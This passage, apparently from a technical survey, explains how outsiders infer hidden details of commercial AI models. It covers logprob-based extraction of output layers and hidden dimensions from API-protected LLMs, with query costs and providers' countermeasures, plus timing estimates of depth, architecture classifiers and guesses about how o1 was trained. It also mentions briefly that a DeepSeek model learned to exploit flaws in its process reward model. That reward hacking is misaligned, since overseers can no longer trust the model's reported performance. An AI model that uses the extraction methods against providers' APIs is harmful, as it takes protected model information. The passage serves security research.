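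A blog post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, suggests 4,608 instead, which is 9 × 512 and would suit the way Nvidia's A100 chips divide up a multiplication. This guess fits the measurement without assuming any faulty outputs, so it seems at least as plausible. However, OpenAI's interface did return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. Finlayson and colleagues had a way to sort the different versions, but some errors may have remained.

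The method can also help an observer detect changes to a provider's model. Each model's W allows only certain combinations of logits, so one full set of probabilities works as a signature. In a test with Pythia-70M, a small open model, an output from one saved version fitted only that version, not those saved just before and after it. If a hosted model's logits change but still fit the old signature, its output layer is probably the same, and the provider may have changed only the system prompt or some earlier layers.

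### Why the output layer stays ambiguous

The matrices extracted from ada and babbage were not exact copies of the originals. For any d-by-d matrix G that has an inverse,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

In the five-token example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave every logit the same. The outputs depend only on the product of W and h, so no number of queries could show which version the company uses. Carlini and colleagues recovered W multiplied by some unknown matrix G. To check their result against the real matrix, they first had to find the G that best aligned the two. In their tests on open models, the remaining error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix.

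An observer can narrow the ambiguity if the model rescales every hidden vector to the same length. The vectors then lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that fitting this ellipsoid leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. But for a model with a hidden dimension of 1,024, the fit has about 525,000 unknowns, and Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to solve a problem that large.

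Even an exact copy of W would be only a small part of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, W has about 525 million parameters, or 6.5% of the total. The method can't extract the earlier layers, because they contain non-linear steps and the argument about rank applies only to a plain matrix multiplication.

### How providers restricted access

In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team says it thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. The team warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed to the attack.

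In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, an OpenAI customer reported that logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs it returned. An observer could therefore no longer use the bias to bring unlikely tokens into the top five.

This increased the number of queries the attack needed but did not prevent it. Without any logprobs, an observer can keep raising a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required shows how far its logit was below the top one. Carlini and colleagues' most efficient version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. A provider could block both attacks by removing the logit bias, but customers who use it for ordinary purposes would lose it too.

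Providers can also falsify the measurement. The team showed that extending the hidden vector with random numbers and adding matching columns to W made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024, with almost no effect on its predictions. An unusual design could also mislead an observer by accident. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* finds that if the model passes its hidden vector through a narrow non-linear stage, the rank can exceed the number of dimensions that carry information.

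OpenAI also restricted logprobs later. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had returned them since o1-preview. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob with reasoning off, but that asking for two or more candidates caused a server error on several of these models. The error may have been a bug, since *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's documented range as 0 to 20 candidates.

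Other providers return more logprobs per token. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got five from Fireworks and Azure, eight from xAI and 20 from the other services that returned any. But these extra values don't help much without a logit bias, because the top 20 candidates for a given prompt are always the same and the observer needs values for thousands of tokens.

### Working from one log-probability at a time

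Without a usable logit bias, an observer can see an unlikely token's logprob only when the model samples that token. NightVision, a method Ellis and colleagues published in 2026, deals with this by sending the same prompts repeatedly until many tokens have each appeared in response to every prompt. The team calls these tokens the common set. Their logprobs form a table with no gaps, and the observer can estimate its rank.

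Suppose one prompt has produced tokens A, B and C, another has produced A, B, C and E, and a third has produced only A and D. The three prompts have only A in common, but if the observer drops the third prompt, the common set grows to A, B and C. NightVision repeatedly drops the prompt or token with the most gaps until no gaps are left. The final table must still have more than d tokens and at least d prompts.

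Ordinary prompts are unsuitable because the model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. The team instead used strings of five random characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, and kept the 20,000 strings that produced the least certain next-token predictions. With one such string, the 100 most likely tokens' share of the probability fell from 68% to 14% when the team raised the temperature to 2. With a more predictable prompt, it fell from 95% to 34%.

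Even if all tokens were equally likely, the method would need a huge number of samples. With V tokens in the vocabulary, m prompts and s samples per prompt, the average size of the common set is

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^s)^m

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, it takes about 870,000 samples per prompt, or more than 17 billion calls in total, for 4,096 tokens to appear in every prompt's samples. Dropping awkward prompts reduces the number of samples needed, while uneven token probabilities increase it. Ellis and colleagues took up to a million samples per prompt.

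The resulting singular values are also harder to interpret because they decline gradually, without the sudden drop seen in 2024. NightVision therefore looks for the sharpest bend in a transformed version of the curve. Part of the difficulty comes from noise in every logprob, because models commonly calculate in a format that keeps only about three significant digits. Compressing the parameters is less of a problem. Carlini and colleagues got the same hidden dimension for LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter, although they had its full logits. On a hosted service, batching also makes logprobs drift, which could blur the bend further.

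For OLMo 3 7B, NightVision narrowed its search to between 3,585 and 4,730 and found a bend very close to the true hidden dimension of 4,096. Llama 3.1 8B has the same hidden dimension, but its search range was 1,655 to 3,077 even with the largest number of samples. The team hadn't collected enough data, so the whole range lay below 4,096 and the estimate was bound to be too low.

NightVision's estimates of hidden dimension had an average error of 23% across 32 open models. Four estimates were exactly right and 12 were within 10%. Guessing 2,048 for every model on the team's list would have been exactly right 11 times, but with an average error of about 41%. NightVision therefore extracts real information, but it is far less reliable than the 2024 attacks. None of the test models had a hidden dimension above 4,096, and estimating a larger dimension would require a larger common set.

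### What it would cost

Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters require more than 200 billion tokens. Their calls used about 40 tokens each, nearly all of them input, so this is about five billion calls. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, one of the newer models that allow logprobs with reasoning off. At those prices, the attack would cost about $440,000:

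195,000 × $2 + 5,000 × $10 = $440,000

The same calls to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna would cost about $22,000. At a thousand calls a second, either attack would take 58 days, and the provider might change the model in that time. The team's largest experiments used four times as many tokens. To get within 30% of the true hidden dimension, NightVision used between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed.

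The team ran all the test models on its own machines. It has not shown that the method works on a commercial service, where rate limits or abuse filters might stop someone from sending billions of strings of random characters.

### Estimating depth from response times

A language model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first token. This stage is called prefill. If the observer sends a very long prompt and asks for only one token in reply, prefill takes up most of the response time. In each layer, a standard model compares the tokens in the prompt with one another, so for long prompts the work grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, n. Ellis and colleagues therefore model the response time as

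T ≈ β × L × n² × d + α

where L is the number of layers. α covers fixed delays, and β depends mainly on how fast the hardware and software are. The team fits both on models with known dimensions, then uses the estimate of d to solve for L.

Suppose a known model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes 2 seconds to process a prompt, excluding fixed delays. A hidden model on the same machine takes 2.5 seconds. If its hidden dimension is also 4,096, it has 32 × 2.5 / 2, or 40 layers, but if its hidden dimension is 5,120, it has 32. An error in the hidden dimension therefore causes an error in the estimated depth.

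To estimate the number of parameters, P, the team assumes that the model is built like Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of V tokens, the formula is roughly

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

For models with at least three billion parameters, the average error was up to about 53% for both depth and parameter count, so an eight-billion-parameter model could appear to have four billion or twelve billion. These errors assume that the observer already knows the correct hidden dimension. When the team used NightVision's own estimates of the hidden dimension on a set of larger models, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. For models below three billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count were often above 100%.

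The timing part of the attack needs only about 10 million tokens. Taking more measurements barely improved the results for larger models, which suggests that most of the error comes from the formula rather than from random variation in the timings.

Hosted services add more sources of error. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks, notes that the wait for the first token includes time spent in a queue as well as prefill. Constant network delays are absorbed into α and cause no error, and an observer can average out some of the random ones. Caching is a bigger problem, because a provider may store its work on a prompt and skip most of the prefill when the same text is sent again. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $8 per million new ones. An observer would have to start each prompt differently to avoid timing the cache.

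The biggest obstacle is that β depends on hardware speed, so a model running on machines twice as fast will appear to have half as many layers. The team transferred its calibration between two kinds of Nvidia chip, with errors still around 50%, but it had models of known size running on both. An outsider studying OpenAI's newest models has no such set of known models running on OpenAI's machines.

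The standard formula also fails for unusual architectures. It would underestimate the number of layers in the Qwen 3.5 models, which have their own slope because some of their layers use a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to n instead of n². Two of IBM's Granite models accepted only 4,096 tokens, too few for prefill to dominate the response time, and the estimates for them had large errors.

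### From hidden dimension to size

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about seven billion parameters per token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about that many. The models that Ellis and colleagues tested support this rule for dense models, since all of those with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have between 7.3 and 9.7 billion parameters.

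Hidden dimension is a poor guide to parameter count for mixtures of experts. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but the Llama model has 1.24 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 30.5 billion. Part of the difference is that the Qwen model has three times as many layers. Most of the rest comes from the 128 experts in each layer, of which the model uses only eight for any token.

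Even with Qwen3-30B-A3B's true depth, as well as its hidden dimension and vocabulary size, the formula based on Llama's proportions gives only 3.2 billion parameters, about a ninth of the total. That happens to be close to the 3.4 billion the model uses for each token. To estimate the total, an observer would also need to know the number and size of the experts, or else use the number of facts the model has memorised.

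## Inferring architecture from the appearance and quirks of outputs

Logprobs have a known algebraic link to a model's hidden dimension, but no such formula connects an image or text to the architecture of the model that generated it. Researchers therefore train a classifier to infer the architecture, using outputs from a calibration set of known models.

These classifiers often do well on models similar to those in the calibration set. But outputs contain many traces besides the one of interest, and a classifier uses whichever traces separate the calibration examples. It may learn to recognise particular models or a style of picture, and then fail on a hidden model unlike those in the set.

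### Training on thousands of small models

The method goes back to *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, in which Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) studied small networks that recognise handwritten digits, not generative models. Each network takes only about five minutes to train, so the team could train 10,000 of them with different designs and training settings. They dropped the least accurate and combined some of the others into groups, which gave 11,282 models. They used 5,000 of these to train a "metamodel", a network that predicts the properties of other networks, and 1,000 as stand-ins for hidden models.

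Each model classified the same 100 digits, giving a probability to each of the ten possible answers. From these 1,000 probabilities, the metamodel predicted 12 properties of the model, such as its number of layers, its optimizer, and which portion of the data it had trained on. The metamodel's average accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It identified the portion of the data 90% of the time, compared with 14.3% for chance, but it distinguished ensembles from single models only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

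Accuracy depended heavily on the level of access:

| What the observer receives for each image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of all ten digits | 73.4% |
| The digits in order of probability | 69.7% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| The most likely digit | 39.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |

The most likely digit gives little away because good models nearly always agree on it. They disagree more about the least likely one.

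A well-chosen query can make up for poor access. Most networks with max pooling, a step that shrinks the image inside the network, classified one specially designed artificial image as a "1", while most networks without it classified the image as a "0". Predictions of max pooling based on that single answer were correct 94.8% of the time. With 100 artificial images and fuller outputs, average accuracy over the 12 properties reached 80.1%.

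Oh and colleagues also tested the metamodel on 19 public classifiers of ordinary photographs from five architecture families. It identified the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 photographs as queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance.

Hidden models may differ from all the examples, so the team also tested the metamodel on digit networks deeper than any it had trained on. It kept 77% of its advantage over chance. But the deeper networks were trained on the same digit dataset as the examples, and an outsider usually doesn't know a hidden model's training data.

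*DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from KnowSum's) removed that advantage. It trained a metamodel on networks that classify cartoons. The metamodel was about 80% accurate on other networks trained on cartoons, but only about 40% accurate on networks trained on photographs or sketches, which was close to chance (39.8%). Changing the training data altered the outputs so much that almost nothing the metamodel had learned about inferring architecture still applied.

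DREAM addresses this problem by training the example networks on several kinds of picture. It then converts their outputs into features that reveal as little as possible about which kind of picture a network trained on, and gives the metamodel only those features. For seven kinds of unfamiliar training data, average accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 56.9%, compared with 43.3% to 50.2% for the older method trained on the same mixture of examples. DREAM is more accurate, but it still gets about half the properties wrong, and it needs example networks that sort pictures into at least some of the same categories as the hidden network.

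### Predicting an image generator's settings from its pictures

With an image generator, the observer may have nothing but finished pictures. For *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 pictures from each of 116 generators, 81 of them GANs. They listed 15 features of each generator's architecture and noted which of ten loss functions its developers had used. (A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise.)

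Their method first extracts a faint pattern, or fingerprint, from a picture. Nobody knows what a generator's true fingerprint looks like, so the team trained this step to favour patterns with the traits earlier researchers had reported: weak, repetitive and mostly in the fine detail. Another network then predicts the generator's settings from the fingerprint. In each round, the team trained on 104 generators and tested on the other 12.

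For architecture settings with a few possible values, such as the type of normalisation, accuracy was 70.6%, only about 10 points above the 60.4% achieved by always guessing the most common value. For loss functions, accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 73.6% for the same guessing strategy. For numerical settings, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.149, compared with 0.164 for always guessing the average. For the number of parameters, which ranged up to 267 million, an error of 0.149 would be about 40 million.

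Asnani and colleagues suggest that practical use would require an error below 0.1, because the two most similar generators in their collection differ in 2 of the 15 architecture features. The method did not achieve an error that low.

*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection to 140 generators, including diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it in steps. Its method also accounts for which settings tend to occur together. For example, a network with more layers usually has more parameters. The method was 77.5% accurate for architecture settings and 83.3% for loss functions, compared with 70.8% and 78.9% for the older method on the same generators.

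Some of this accuracy may come from recognising familiar types of model. The team found architecture settings easier to predict in the larger collection than in the original one, which had no diffusion models, and suggests this is because diffusion models have similar designs. A classifier that recognises a picture as coming from a diffusion model can predict the usual settings without detecting any of them in the picture. It would wrongly predict the same settings for a hidden diffusion model with an unusual design. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested generators outside their collection and that the method can't predict a setting missing from its list.

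### How easily a classifier recognises individual generators

A classifier can usually identify which generator made a picture if its training set included pictures from that generator. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small network on patches of 64 by 64 pixels and averaged its results over the whole picture. It identified the right source for 98.9% of pictures from one set of 25 generators and 95.0% from another set of 27, compared with about 4% for guessing. Around ten of the 25 share the same autoencoder, the component that converts a compressed representation into pixels, so the classifier must also be using traces that don't come from the autoencoder.

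This success complicates inferring architecture. If every generator leaves such distinctive traces, a classifier trained on only one or two generators with a given architecture can score almost perfectly by recognising those generators rather than their architecture. Livne and colleagues also left ten of the 27 generators out of training. Their classifier's confidence was often low enough to flag these as unfamiliar, but it confidently attributed fine-tuned versions of a known model to a related model.

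Some traces in a generated image come from the seed, the number that fixes the random noise at the start, rather than from the model's design. In *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish 12 generators and real photographs, with an accuracy of about 90% (chance was 7.7%). They then kept the generator the same and changed only the seed. A second classifier was more than 98% accurate at identifying which of ten seeds had produced an image.

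The subject of the picture matters too. When Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures made from ordinary photo captions, it scored 89% on new pictures of that kind but 69% on pictures the same generators made from more imaginative prompts. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of Animagine XL, a generator whose training examples would mostly be anime. A classifier might learn to link all anime to Animagine XL and fail when someone asks that generator for a realistic scene.

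Xu and colleagues also found that their classifier often confused versions 5.2 and 6 of Midjourney, a commercial generator whose architecture is hidden. They inferred that the two versions probably have similar architectures. That is plausible, but the classifier could also confuse two different architectures if the company had given them the same training pictures and house style.

There is some evidence that generators of the same broad type leave common traces. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) reports that correct top matches rose by more than 30% when the task was to distinguish only broad types, not individual diffusion models. But having fewer categories makes any such task easier.

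### Does GPT-4o use diffusion to draw?

In March 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new image generator without explaining how it worked. Yan and colleagues considered two designs, both containing an autoregressive model, which predicts a picture step by step. In a visual autoregressive (VAR) design, the model predicts a small, blurry version of the whole picture and then a series of sharper ones. In the alternative, the model predicts a sequence of intermediate tokens, and a diffusion model turns them into pixels. ChatGPT showed its pictures gradually coming into focus, which seemed to favour VAR.

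To decide whether GPT-4o uses a VAR generator or a diffusion decoder, the team made 10,000 pictures with each type, using the same prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion, which the team considers strong evidence that GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder.

The evidence is weaker than 20,000 pictures would suggest. The classifier could give only two answers, so it would have labelled GPT-4o as one or the other even if OpenAI had used a third design. The pictures also seem to have come from only one generator of each type. Yan and colleagues don't name the generators or report the classifier's accuracy, but even a perfect score would show only that it could tell those two generators apart. It could have done so by colour or sharpness, and GPT-4o's pictures may simply have looked more like one set than the other.

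Suppose a classifier of this kind labels 80% of unfamiliar diffusion generators as diffusion, but also 40% of unfamiliar VAR generators. Its "diffusion" label for GPT-4o would then only double the odds of diffusion over VAR. Testing thousands more of GPT-4o's pictures wouldn't help, because they all come from the same generator.

GPT-4o may also process its pictures after decoding them. When given a blurry picture and asked for the same picture back, it returned a sharp one, which suggests a built-in upscaling step. Many upscalers are themselves diffusion models, so this step could leave traces of diffusion on a picture from a VAR decoder.

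The evidence for upscaling is inconsistent. Yan and colleagues write that NPR, a detector that looks for traces of upscaling, achieved 99% accuracy on GPT-4o's pictures, but their results table gives 78.25%. At 99%, NPR would rank second of the seven detectors they tested, which would fit their explanation, but at 78.25% it ranks fourth, which is little evidence of upscaling in particular. They also write that most of the detectors exceeded 95%, but only one does in the table.

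The team also speculates about how GPT-4o represents uploaded pictures. Some models convert a picture into tokens from a fixed list, while others use vectors that can take any value. GPT-4o couldn't reproduce a picture exactly, and the team takes this as a sign that it doesn't use a fixed list, because systems that do are known for stable reconstructions. But random sampling or the suspected upscaling could also have changed the picture.

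OpenAI's system card for the image generator, a document mainly about safety, describes the model as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL-E, which is a diffusion model. Both designs that the team considered are autoregressive, so this description is consistent with both and doesn't contradict the classifier's result.

OpenAI's *Pagpapakilala ng 4o Image Generation* (2025), the Filipino version of the launch announcement, includes a sample picture of a woman writing on a whiteboard. The prompt specifies what she writes. The text suggests combining an autoregressive model with "a powerful decoder", and a diagram at the bottom reads "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels".

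GPT-4o probably uses a diffusion decoder. The whiteboard diagram matches that design, and OpenAI chose it to introduce this particular image generator. The whiteboard isn't technical documentation, and the author of the prompt could have been simplifying or teasing, but the diagram is still better evidence than the classifier.

A stronger test would use several generators of each type, put some of their pictures through upscalers, and check the classifier on generators it hadn't seen. Autoregressive generators can also be tested in a different way. *PRADA* (Damm, Ricker et al., 2025) compares the probabilities a candidate model assigns to a picture's tokens with and without a condition such as the prompt. The ratio of these probabilities has a characteristic pattern when the candidate made the picture. But the observer needs the candidate's own probabilities, so the test works only with models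 the observer can run, which excludes GPT-4o.

### Finding the subject of fine-tuning data

Researchers can also use a classifier to look for traces of training data in a model's text, even when the prompts are unrelated to that data. For *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, separately on 18 public datasets covering medicine, computer code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. Rane made two fine-tuned versions for each dataset, 36 in all, using LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

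Every version answered the same 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." A simple classifier then predicted the subject of the fine-tuning data from the answers' length, their most common tokens, and a vector summarising their meaning. To test the classifier, Rane removed both versions trained on one dataset, fitted it to the other 34, and used it to predict the subject of the missing pair's data.

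The classifier was right for 23 of the 36 versions, an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.20 for guessing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.78 if the 36 results are independent. The results aren't fully independent, because the two versions from each dataset learned from the same examples. When Rane allowed for this, the interval widened to between 0.42 and 0.86, still well above chance. Adding information from token probabilities did not change the accuracy.

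Removing whole datasets from the training data was essential. In a pilot, the classifier trained on one version from each dataset and predicted the subject of the other with 100% accuracy. A control experiment showed that it was recognising the dataset and hadn't necessarily learned anything about the subject. An image classifier can similarly recognise a generator without learning its architecture.

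The observer had several advantages in this experiment. All 36 versions had the same base model and nearly the same training recipe, and the five subjects were easy to tell apart. Even so, four of the 13 errors were confusions between code and mathematics. The post-training of a commercial model mixes many subjects, and an outsider generally can't fine-tune the same base model to produce examples for comparison. Rane's method is better suited to a small company's model that is plainly a modified version of a known open one.

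### GPT-4's varying answers at temperature zero

People have also inferred architecture from a model's quirks without using a classifier. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in 2023 users noticed that GPT-4 often didn't. Sherman Chann tested this in a blog post that August, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*. When he sent the same prompt 30 times, GPT-4 gave about 12 different answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about four.

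Chann suggested that GPT-4's answers varied because it is a mixture of experts. In some mixtures, each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens from a batch of users' requests. If other users' tokens fill an expert, the model handles the next token differently, so the answer depends on the other requests in the batch. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's architecture secret, but the varying answers seemed to support existing rumours that it was a mixture of experts.

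In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a more general explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

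The software that runs language models often changes the order of its additions when the batch size changes, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may be different.

The team tested this by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The team then rewrote the relevant software so that it always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

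Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture of experts, so the experiment doesn't show how much a dense model's answers would vary. But the variation disappeared when the team changed the software, even though the model was still a mixture of experts. The rounding problem also affects dense models, because they use many of the same operations. Variation in a model's answers at temperature zero therefore doesn't show that it is a mixture of experts.

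Limits on how many tokens each expert can process may still have contributed to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Busier servers, different software or more near-ties between tokens could also explain it. To separate these causes, Chann would have needed to compare dense and mixture-of-experts models of known design on the same machines under the same load. Nobody outside OpenAI could arrange that for GPT-4.

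## Inferring how a model was supervised

Outsiders also use a model's behaviour to guess how its developer trained it. For example, they try to infer the supervision granularity, which is how coarse or fine the training signal was. A teacher who marks every line of an exam paper gives finer supervision than one who writes only a mark at the bottom.

The best-known guess of this kind was that OpenAI must have rewarded each step of its o1 model's reasoning. Many people believed this until a Chinese company produced similar behaviour by rewarding only final answers. Attempts to identify which model another model learned from have been more successful, but it is hard to distinguish deliberate copying from shared web data.

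### Coarse and fine training signals

A reasoning model can be trained with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, or a process reward, which scores each step. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a five-line solution with a mistake on the fourth line. An outcome reward marks the whole solution wrong, while a process reward marks the first three lines right and the last two wrong.

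Outcome rewards are easy to assign because a program can compare an answer with the known solution, while process rewards require people or another model to judge the steps. But a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step and still receive the full outcome reward. An observer might therefore take sound intermediate steps, as well as frequent checking and correction, as signs of process rewards.

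Image generators learn from captioned pictures. A coarse caption, such as "a red cup beside a blue plate", describes the whole picture, so the model must infer which region is the cup. Finer supervision labels each object and its position. If a generator reliably gives several objects the right colours and places, it may have been trained with finer labels. However, longer captions, a better text encoder or a larger model could produce the same result.

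In speech recognition, fine supervision gives the start and end of every sound, while coarse supervision gives only a transcript. Suppose a recording of "cat" has five time slices and three sounds. If each sound fills at least one slice, there are six ways to line them up. A model trained on the transcript alone can learn by raising the total probability of all six:

P(transcript) = Σ P(alignment)

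A service can calculate timings afterwards with a separate program, so accurate timings in the output don't prove that the developer used aligned labels.

A controlled test would be to train the same model twice on the same examples, changing only how fine-grained the labels are, and then check whether someone who sees only the outputs can tell the two versions apart. The debate about o1 relied on a much less controlled comparison between models from different companies.

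### What outsiders inferred from o1

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). It had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the behaviour that earns rewards is strengthened. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI didn't explain what it had rewarded in training. It also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead, so outsiders had only a few complete examples to study.

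From these examples, Zeng and colleagues listed six behaviours: analysing the problem, dividing it into parts, working through them, proposing alternatives, checking results and correcting errors. In one science problem, o1 wrote "Wait, the correct formula is" and replaced its equation. The team thought OpenAI had probably used process rewards for mathematics and code, where solutions are long and a single reward at the end gives little guidance.

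Zeng and colleagues also believed that o1 relied on search, both in training and when answering users. In a tree search, a system generates several possible next steps, scores them, and continues from the most promising. They argued that ordinary sampling would find good solutions inefficiently among so many possibilities. They presented their ideas about o1's rewards as speculation.

Others made similar guesses. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) hypothesises that OpenAI rewarded each step for how much it helped solve the problem. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce o1 with trees of reasoning steps and a reward model that scored each step. The project used PRM800K, a dataset of step ratings that OpenAI had released. The dataset made process rewards a reasonable guess, but it was evidence of OpenAI's research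 interests and did not come from o1's outputs.

The announcement also reported that o1's AIME score rose to 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function. So OpenAI had a model that could score solutions. But that model may have scored only complete solutions, and OpenAI mentioned using it only to select answers in tests, not to train o1.

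### DeepSeek's counterexample

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the more informative of them, DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of training on example answers, and rewarded only correct final answers and the required layout. Programs checked the mathematics answers and ran the code against test cases.

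The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and training compared each response's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that four of the 16 responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The advantage applies to the whole response, so when the final answer is right, training reinforces a faulty step as much as a sound one.

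During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, reflected on it and tried alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Outsiders had taken the same behaviours in o1 as signs of process rewards or search.

R1-Zero might have picked up the behaviour before the rewards began. DeepSeek released the underlying model in December 2024, after o1 came out, and acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To address this, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Copying from o1 is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although a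 higher score is less direct evidence than a count of how often the model checked itself.

Rewarding final answers doesn't always work. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model barely improved on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. A model that never corrects itself could therefore have been trained with the same rewards as R1-Zero but from a weaker base model.

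DeepSeek also tried the methods that outsiders had attributed to OpenAI, including process rewards. It had trouble defining a reasoning step and judging whether a step was correct, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. DeepSeek found process rewards useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

DeepSeek's attempt at tree search struggled with the huge number of ways a text can continue. Limiting the choices at each point could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and DeepSeek had difficulty training a model to judge unfinished ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no scores for these failed attempts, so they aren't a controlled comparison. DeepSeek cautions that both methods might still work for someone else.

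R1-Zero developed o1-like behaviour without process rewards or tree search, so neither is necessary. OpenAI could still have trained o1 by rewarding final answers, rewarding steps, using search or combining all three. DeepSeek's experience makes rewarding final answers a more plausible guess than before, because it is simpler and evidently works. But this guess is based almost entirely on what a sensible engineer would choose, rather than on o1's outputs.

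Language mixing in the reasoning may be more informative. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Mixed languages in a model's raw reasoning are therefore weak evidence that its developer did not reward keeping to one language. The mixing also depends on the languages in the pretraining data, and an observer can't look for it if the company hides the reasoning.

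A model can also learn this style of reasoning by imitation. DeepSeek trained smaller models to copy R1, and one with 32 billion parameters outperformed a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with rewards. R1-like reasoning in a model's outputs may therefore result from rewards used to train a different model.

### Looking for a model's teacher

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Some companies' terms of service forbid customers from distilling their models, so these companies have a commercial reason to detect it.

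Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from a fixed list of candidates. Shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective and two nouns, were more useful because students tended to favour the same ones as their teachers. Like the classifiers for image generators, the method can't identify a teacher that isn't on the list.

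Investigators with more access can compare probabilities. For each sentence a distilled model writes, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how likely the teacher and the original student were to write it. A sentence that was likely for the teacher but unlikely for the original student probably came from the teacher. The method requires a copy of the student from before distillation, which outsiders seldom have for a closed model.

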